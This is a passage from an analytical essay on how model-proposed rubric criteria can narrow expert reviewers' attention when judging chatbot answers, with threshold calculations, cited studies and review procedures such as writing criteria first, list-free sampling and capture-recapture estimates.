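as long as p is greater than q. Suppose p = 0.9, q = 0.2 and q₀ = 0.5, so that she finds half the flaws unaided, nearly all the listed ones, and only a fifth of the unlisted ones. The threshold is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. A list that covers more than 43% of the flaws helps her, and one that covers less makes her worse than she would be with no list at all.

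The generators in *RubricBench* covered between 26% and 54% of the reference criteria, so some fall below this threshold and some above it. With the assumed values, the reviewer would find 50% of the flaws with no list, 38% with the list that had the lowest coverage, and 58% with the list that had the highest. The threshold depends heavily on these assumptions.

| Situation | p | q | q₀ | Coverage needed |
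|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 43% |
| She keeps looking for unlisted flaws | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20% |
| The criteria are hard to apply | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 75% |
| She is very good without a list | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 71% |

If the list doesn't distract her at all, q equals q₀ and any coverage above zero helps. The case against proposed criteria therefore depends on how far q falls below q₀, and none of the experiments above measured both for the same reviewers. The gorilla study gives something like q, since 17% of the radiologists noticed an object unrelated to their task. It gives no q₀, because all of them were searching for nodules. The 17% is close to the assumed 0.2 only by coincidence, so it doesn't support the threshold.

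The last row of the table shows, a little surprisingly, that a list must be better to help a more skilled reviewer, because distraction makes her miss more of what she would have noticed on her own. The same proposed list may therefore help a new dietitian but make an experienced one's review worse, unless she is also harder to distract.

The model gives all flaws equal weight, so a rise in the share found can hide a drop in detection of the most serious ones. Suppose a list covers 80% of the flaws but not advice to stop taking medicine. With the starting values, the dietitian finds 76% of all flaws, up from 50%, but her chance of catching the dangerous advice falls from 50% to 20%.

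Adding a second reviewer who uses the same list doesn't make up for this. If two dietitians' chances of catching the dangerous advice are independent, at least one of them catches it 75% of the time without the list (1 − 0.5²) and 36% of the time with it (1 − 0.8²). Their chances probably aren't independent, because the list distracts both of them in the same way.

### When the two models miss the same things

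The c in the formula is the share of *flaws* that the list covers, while studies of generated criteria measure the share of reference *criteria* that it covers. The two shares are equal only if the outputs fail listed and unlisted criteria equally often. This is unlikely if the proposing model and the judged model are the same, or tend to omit the same things. For example, a model that leaves fluids out of its criteria may well leave them out of its answers too.

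Suppose that ten criteria matter for the Crohn's question, and the proposed list contains six of them. Its coverage of criteria is 60%, comfortably above the 43% threshold. Now suppose that the chatbot's answers fail each listed criterion 10% of the time and each unlisted one 45% of the time. An average answer then has 6 × 0.10 = 0.6 listed flaws and 4 × 0.45 = 1.8 unlisted ones, so the list covers only a quarter of the flaws:

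0.6 / (0.6 + 1.8) = 25%

With the starting values, the dietitian finds 37.5% of the flaws, fewer than the 50% she would find without a list. If the answers had failed all ten criteria equally often, she would have found 62% with the same list. She could not easily notice the difference. The answers would score 90% on average against the list, which would look like evidence that the chatbot is good.

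Direct evidence that models share blind spots in this way is scarce. The safety pairs in *RubricBench* come closest. Without criteria, DeepSeek-v3.2 chose the better answer in 33.8% of these pairs and GPT-4o-mini in 32.9%. With criteria the models generated themselves, DeepSeek scored 31% to 39% and GPT-4o-mini 31% to 35%. With human criteria, DeepSeek reached 95.0%. Writing out criteria didn't make either model consider whether the request deserved a refusal. Both seem to have left out of their criteria what they overlooked when judging without any.

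With only about 80 safety pairs, a gap of a few points between conditions means little, but the jump to 95% is far too large to be chance. The results also compare a model's criteria with its judgements, not with its own answers. Many models that would refuse a harmful request might still not list refusal as a criterion. So the results make it plausible, but don't show, that the model proposing criteria and the model being judged share blind spots.

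Using a different model to propose the criteria would help only if its gaps were different. In the nutrition study by Szymanski and colleagues, the five models came from three companies, but none wrote a criterion that called for follow-up questions, so switching between them would not have fixed that omission. The overlap in gaps can't be complete, however, because the same models wrote about as many criteria on hydration as the dietitians did, and a model can sometimes criticise a fault it would have made itself.

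### Whether human-written lists do the same

A supporter of proposed criteria could object that all of this applies to any list, not just one proposed by a model. Engineers and psychologists drew up the fault trees, and people gave the radiologists their task. A dietitian who scores answers with a colleague's rubric can also miss what the colleague forgot. The formula for the threshold doesn't depend on who wrote the list.

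The objection is right that criteria narrow attention. The human criteria in *RubricBench* narrowed it too, so the 92% can't be a result of leaving people's attention free. Those short lists worked because they directed annotators' limited attention to what made one answer better than the other, and they probably helped by keeping them from being impressed by length and formatting.

Human-written and model-written lists differ in quality and in how their gaps relate to the outputs. Generated lists have low measured coverage, at least when compared with human reference lists. A dietitian's gaps have no particular reason to match a chatbot's. If she forgets to list fibre, the chatbot may or may not have handled fibre badly, so her omission weakens the review but doesn't steer her away from where flaws are most likely.

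A list the reviewer wrote herself probably also distracts her less than one she received, because it contains what she would have looked for anyway. She is more likely to doubt that it is complete, since she knows how she put it together. Both points are guesses, and they don't apply to a rubric from a colleague or a professional body, which she may trust even more than a model's.

Criteria proposed by a model may also spread the same mistake to many reviewers. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research on labelling text in which people who corrected a machine's labels made more systematic errors and fewer random ones than people who worked alone. If forty clinics each ask a dietitian to write a rubric, some dietitians will forget about medicine and others will include it, so the clinics would find the gap by comparing rubrics. If all forty ask the same model, they may all get a rubric that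 leaves out medicine.

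## Review procedures that limit the model's influence, and how to test them

A clinic can reduce the influence of a model's proposed list of criteria by controlling when the dietitian sees it, and can look for gaps by comparing the list with other sources. The evidence for these procedures comes from research on AI answers, interviews, essay marking and peer review. None of that research tests a procedure on experts applying model-proposed criteria, so it can only suggest which procedures are worth trying.

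### Writing criteria before seeing the model's

The dietitian can write down her own criteria before she looks at the model's, then merge the two lists. This is meant to keep her from forgetting that she cares about fluids if the model's list looks complete but leaves them out.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested a similar idea with AI answers. They asked 199 online workers to look at pictures of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each, and replace it with a lower-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested swaps, but it was wrong a quarter of the time. Some workers saw its suggestions at once. Others had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them. These requirements are called *cognitive forcing functions* because they are meant to make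 people think before they accept advice.

| | Picked the right ingredient to remove, when the AI was wrong | The same, on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI's suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| A forcing function first | 27% | 57% |

The forcing functions recovered almost half of the accuracy workers lost when they saw wrong advice, and they didn't reduce accuracy overall. The experiment also resembles the problem of incomplete lists, because the AI's errors all came from failing to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. Its list therefore left out the most important item, even though that item was in the picture. The comparison is limited because the AI also gave the workers an answer to copy, and the workers weren't experts.

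The three forcing functions didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait. The benefit may depend on the reviewer. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking got the whole swap right more often with a forcing function (11%, against 2% without one), while the gain for other people was too small to distinguish from chance (6%, against 3%).

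Participants found the system more complex when it included a forcing function, and those who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A clinic therefore shouldn't choose a review procedure by asking its reviewers which one they prefer.

In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, people took about 10 minutes per scenario to write a list of criteria from the request alone. That is little time if the clinic is reviewing 40 answers to one question, but 40 different questions would take nearly seven hours. Writing these lists also gives up most of the time the model was supposed to save, so the model's list is then worth using only if it adds something useful to the expert's own.

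### A staged workflow

Szymanski and colleagues propose a workflow in which experts, lay people and models contribute at different stages. Experts first write criteria from the task alone, before they see any outputs. A model, which also hasn't seen the outputs, suggests routine checks that an answer covers everything requested. It can also help people turn vague preferences into statements reviewers can check.

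If there is enough money, the experts come back once the outputs exist. They mark errors, note missing information and comment on the reasoning instead of scoring the outputs quickly. Lay users judge layout and readability during usability tests that a developer would probably run anyway, so their contribution costs little.

This order mainly keeps the outputs from influencing the criteria. It does less to keep the model's criteria from influencing the experts, because both sets of criteria belong to the first stage and the workflow doesn't require the experts to finish theirs first. Szymanski and colleagues also suggest including the experts' criteria, if there are any, in the model's prompt. This would probably improve the model's suggestions, but its list would no longer be an independent check on the experts' list. A clinic that wanted both benefits could ask the model twice, first without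 the dietitian's list and then with it.

They also warn against making every criterion as precise as possible. Some of their participants left criteria broad on purpose, to mark points that people would need to discuss. A model that made these criteria precise would remove that signal.

Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that the workflow hasn't been tested in practice. It follows sensibly from their comparison of who writes which criteria, but they don't know whether it leads to better verdicts.

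### Whether the overall judgement comes first or last

The dietitian could also record an overall judgement of each answer before she sees any criteria. If she fails an answer that then scores 87 on the list, either she was wrong or the list is missing something, and the clinic can find out which. This takes little extra time, because she has to read the answer anyway. Singer and LeMahieu, in *The Effect of Scoring Order*, recommend the same order for marking writing when readers have to give both kinds of score.

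Lovallo's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* recommends the opposite order. It describes the *mediating assessments protocol*, which he developed with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony for decisions such as whether to buy a company. The decision-makers choose a handful of key attributes in advance, score each one separately on the evidence, and discuss the decision as a whole only after seeing all the scores. They wait because people form impressions quickly, on little evidence, and then interpret later evidence to fit them. For example, a dietitian who has already failed an answer for its breezy tone may judge its advice on fibre more harshly.

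The protocol's main support comes from interviews in the Israeli Army. In 1956 Kahneman replaced interviewers' overall ratings of recruits with separate scores for six traits, including punctuality and sense of duty. The simple average of these scores predicted performance better than an intuitive rating from an unstructured interview. The interviewer's intuitive rating *after* scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best.

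This is good evidence for scoring separate traits, but it doesn't settle which order is better when the list has gaps. Lovallo describes a comparison of structured and unstructured interviews, not of two orders within the same structured interview. Kahneman also chose the traits himself. If he had left out the one that mattered most, a late overall rating might have left it out too. Lovallo reports that members of a venture capital firm believe the protocol improved some of their investments, but says the effect will take years to measure.

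| Order | What it guards against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement first | The list shapes the overall judgement | The first impression colours the scores on each criterion |
| Criteria first | The first impression colours the scores | A gap in the list carries over into the overall judgement |

The better order depends on how much the clinic trusts the list. If dietitians have already tested the criteria on many answers, first impressions are probably the greater danger, and reviewers should score the criteria before making an overall judgement. A list that a model has just proposed is more likely to have a serious gap, so it makes sense to record the overall judgement first. Two reviewers could cover both risks, with one judging the answers without seeing the list and the other only scoring criteria, but this doubles the reading. A compromise that needs only one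 dietitian is to have her judge all 40 answers on Monday and score them in a different order on Thursday, when she may have forgotten some of her first impressions.

Whichever order it chooses, the clinic should keep Lovallo's exception for deal-breakers, such as evidence of fraud at a company a board wants to buy. A deal-breaker works like a veto, but the dietitian should be able to use it even if the problem isn't on the list.

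A clinic that changes the order halfway through a review also can't safely compare the verdicts from before and after. In experiments with consumers, *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated high-quality services higher when they gave the rating before writing a review than when they wrote the review first. The quality of the services was the same in both cases, and the finding doesn't show which rating was more accurate.

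### Measuring how far the list moves her

An early judgement also lets the clinic measure the list's influence. Rosbach and colleagues describe a measure from research on advice, the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The score from a list of criteria can stand in for the advice, since the list itself doesn't recommend a verdict. For example, if the dietitian's first score for an answer is 40 out of 100, the list's score is 80 and her final score is 60, the weight is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. The measure is undefined when her first score equals the list's score, because the denominator is zero.

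A high weight isn't necessarily a bad sign, since the list may have reminded the reviewer of strengths she had overlooked. It is more worrying if she first marked an answer down for a flaw the list omits, then raised her verdict after seeing its high score. An early judgement makes such a change visible but doesn't prevent it. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues made their own estimates first, but still sometimes changed a correct estimate to a wrong one when assisted by the AI.

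### Four reviewers and one AI critique

In another procedure, the model writes the critique and humans make the judgement. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, 2026) tried this on one paper that a machine-learning conference had rejected. ChatGPT-5.1 wrote a detailed critique without giving a rating. Under the procedure, human supervisors record where they agree and disagree with the critique, and what it leaves out, before they reach their own judgement. Four researchers acted as supervisors. In a second track, the model read the original reviewers' critiques, inferred what rating each seemed to support, and looked for faults in them.

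The four supervisors rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique may have anchored the supervisors near the borderline. This is plausible, since all four read the same account of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Two of them never opened the paper, so they had little chance of noticing anything missing from the critique.

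But one paper can't show anchoring. The researchers chose this paper partly because its reviewers had disagreed so much, and a new panel would probably have disagreed less even without an AI critique. The conference's scale has no 4 or 7, and its 5 and 6 mean just below and just above the acceptance threshold. Two of the original four reviewers gave one of these borderline ratings. If each of the four supervisors had an independent 50% chance of doing the same, all four would do so one time in 16. The original reviewers also gave their ratings after the authors had replied, while the supervisors saw no reply. Testing for anchoring would require many papers and a second group of supervisors who rated them without the critique.

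All four supervisors found the task easier than an ordinary review, and three thought it improved their work. The fourth, who had read the paper, thought it made the work worse and worried that the critique might be biased. As with the forcing functions, reviewers' comfort isn't good evidence that the procedure works.

In a side experiment, ChatGPT rated the paper an 8 based on its own critique, in which it found no faults. The human supervisors had read the same critique and given ratings of 5 or 6. ChatGPT also found at least one fault in each of the four human critiques. This is a single case, but it suggests that a clinic shouldn't rely on the model that proposed a list to judge whether the list is complete.

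### Looking for flaws outside the list

A review form can include the question "What is the most serious problem that no criterion covers?" This adds one question per answer and gives the dietitian somewhere to record the advice about medicine. It probably isn't enough by itself, because people shown the incomplete fault trees had a branch for "all other problems" and still put too few cases there. The question may work better if she answers it before scoring the criteria, and if she has to quote the passage that worries her or confirm that she found none. A compulsory question could produce trivial complaints, so a colleague should check the problems she reports.

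The clinic can also ask several model families to propose criteria, which targets gaps specific to one model. Generating the extra lists costs almost nothing, but someone has to merge them, and the merged list is longer. How much this helps depends on whether the models miss the same criteria. Suppose each of three models proposes half of the criteria that matter. If their gaps are unrelated, the combined list covers 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). If no model would propose 30% of the criteria, and the gaps are otherwise unrelated, the combined list covers only about 68%, and adding more models cannot raise coverage above 70%. Some shared gaps are likely, since all five models in the nutrition study failed to propose follow-up questions.

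Finally, someone can review a sample of the answers without any list. This doesn't stop the list from influencing the main review, but it can reveal what the list causes reviewers to miss. The reviewer should be someone who hasn't seen the criteria, because a dietitian who has just applied them 32 times can't easily forget them. Reviewing eight answers would take about half an hour at the speed at which physicians judged whole answers in the study by Bologna and colleagues.

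A small sample finds common flaws more reliably than rare ones. If six of 40 answers tell the woman to stop her medicine, a random sample of eight has a 76% chance of including at least one. If only one answer does, the chance is 20%. If the reviewer catches such advice only half the time, these figures fall to 48% and 10%. A list-free sample is therefore a reasonable way to look for serious gaps in the criteria, but finding none is weak evidence that none exist.

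### Estimating what both lists missed

If the dietitian and the model write their lists of criteria separately, the overlap can be used to estimate how many criteria both missed. Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate fish populations by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next. Software engineers have used it to estimate how many faults remain in a program after two people have inspected it.

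Suppose that the dietitian lists 12 valid criteria and the model lists 15, and that six appear on both lists. The model found six of the dietitian's 12, which is half. If it is equally good at finding the criteria that she missed, it found half of all the criteria that matter, so its 15 imply a total of 30:

estimated total = (12 × 15) / 6 = 30

Together they found 12 + 15 − 6 = 21 different criteria, which leaves about nine that both missed.

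The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent. If the dietitian and the model both tend to think of the obvious criteria and miss the obscure ones, their lists will overlap more than chance would predict, and the estimate will be too low. With 40 criteria in all, for example, independent lists of these sizes would share 4.5 on average. A common preference for the obvious could easily raise that to six, and the formula would then give 30 instead of 40. Criteria that neither could ever think of don't affect the overlap, so the estimate can't account for them.

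Two similar models make this much worse. If each lists 15 criteria and they share 12, the formula estimates a total of about 19, and the models have already found 18 of them. The lists would seem almost complete, but the high overlap may only mean the models learned from similar text. The method needs sources that are as different as possible, such as a dietitian and a model, or two dietitians who trained in different places.

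The estimate can also be too high. If dietitians mostly think of questions to ask the patient and models mostly think of facts to include, their lists will overlap less than independent lists would. Bad criteria also inflate the estimate. If three of the model's 15 criteria are worthless and only the model proposed them, removing them lowers the estimated total from 30 to 24 and the estimated number missed from nine to six. The dietitian should therefore delete bad criteria before anyone calculates the estimate.

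With lists this short, a single decision about whether two criteria match also changes the answer a lot:

| Criteria on both lists | Estimated total | Estimated number that both missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 | 14 |
| 6 | 30 | 9 |
| 7 | 26 | 6 |

The estimate of nine missing criteria is useful as a warning but should not be reported as a finding. A clinic that gets a figure in this range should ask another dietitian for a list before it relies on the first two. The estimate is only of approximately how many criteria are missing, so someone still has to identify them.

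### An experiment that could settle the main question

None of these procedures reveals whether a proposed list makes experts miss things that they would otherwise have noticed. To find out, researchers could plant known flaws in answers and give reviewers different lists. They would assign dietitians at random to four groups, which would review the same answers with

- no list,
- a list that the reviewer wrote herself,
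- a list that a model proposed, or
- a list that another dietitian wrote.

Both the model's list and the other dietitian's list would cover half of the planted flaws, and both would omit the other half. The two lists should be equally long and carry no author's name, so that reviewers respond to the criteria and not to the source. Some answers should contain no planted flaw, because a reviewer who objected to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The test should include many different flaws, since a result based only on advice about medicine might not hold for anything else.

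The group without a list shows how easy each flaw is to notice unaided. Because the flaws that lists omit may be harder to spot anyway, comparing covered flaws with omitted ones within the model's group would confuse the list's effect with the flaws' difficulty. Comparing the same flaws across groups avoids this problem. The results would also supply the three probabilities in the earlier formula for when a list helps.

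The invented figures below show how often each group might find the omitted flaws, depending on which explanation is right.

| Explanation | No list | Own list | Model's list | Another expert's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists don't distract reviewers | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Any list distracts them | 50% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Only someone else's list distracts them | 50% | 50% | 35% | 35% |
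| Only a model's list distracts them | 50% | 50% | 35% | 50% |

The second column needs care because each reviewer's own list will omit different flaws, which may be the ones she is worst at noticing. Researchers could ask every reviewer to write a list a few weeks beforehand but let only one group use it. They could then compare that group with reviewers who worked without their lists but had omitted the same flaws from them. However, writing a list is itself one of the safeguards, so it might slightly protect the group that later receives the model's list.

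The experiment would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 35%, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.50 − 0.35)² ≈ 166

judgements of omitted flaws. A slightly more exact formula gives 170. This assumes that the judgements are independent, which they won't be if each dietitian reviews several answers, because a careful reviewer will tend to do well on all of them. If each reviewer makes m judgements and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same reviewer, the number needed grows by a factor of

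1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten omitted flaws per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Each group then needs about 323 judgements, which takes 33 dietitians instead of 17, so the four groups need 132 dietitians. If each dietitian also reviews ten answers with covered flaws and ten with no flaws, she will review 30 answers, which takes around two hours at about four minutes each. At the $100 an hour that Shah and colleagues assumed for clinicians, the reviewing would cost about $26,000, which a company that sells medical chatbots could easily afford.

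An experiment of this size could show whether lists distract experts, but it would probably be too small to show whether a model's list distracts them more than a colleague's. If the two groups found 35% and 40% of the omitted flaws, researchers would need nearly 1,500 independent judgements per group to detect the difference.

Planted flaws also can't show how often a model's list omits the flaws that real chatbots produce. To measure that, a panel of dietitians could search real answers for flaws without a list, then check how many the model's criteria cover. This is a smaller job, and it would directly test whether the proposing model and the judged model miss the same things.

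A clinic can also plant flawed answers in its own reviews, though the results won't be very precise. If it adds ten flawed answers among the 40 and the dietitian catches five, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. But if all ten tell the woman to stop taking her medicine and the dietitian approves every one, the clinic has enough evidence to stop using the list.
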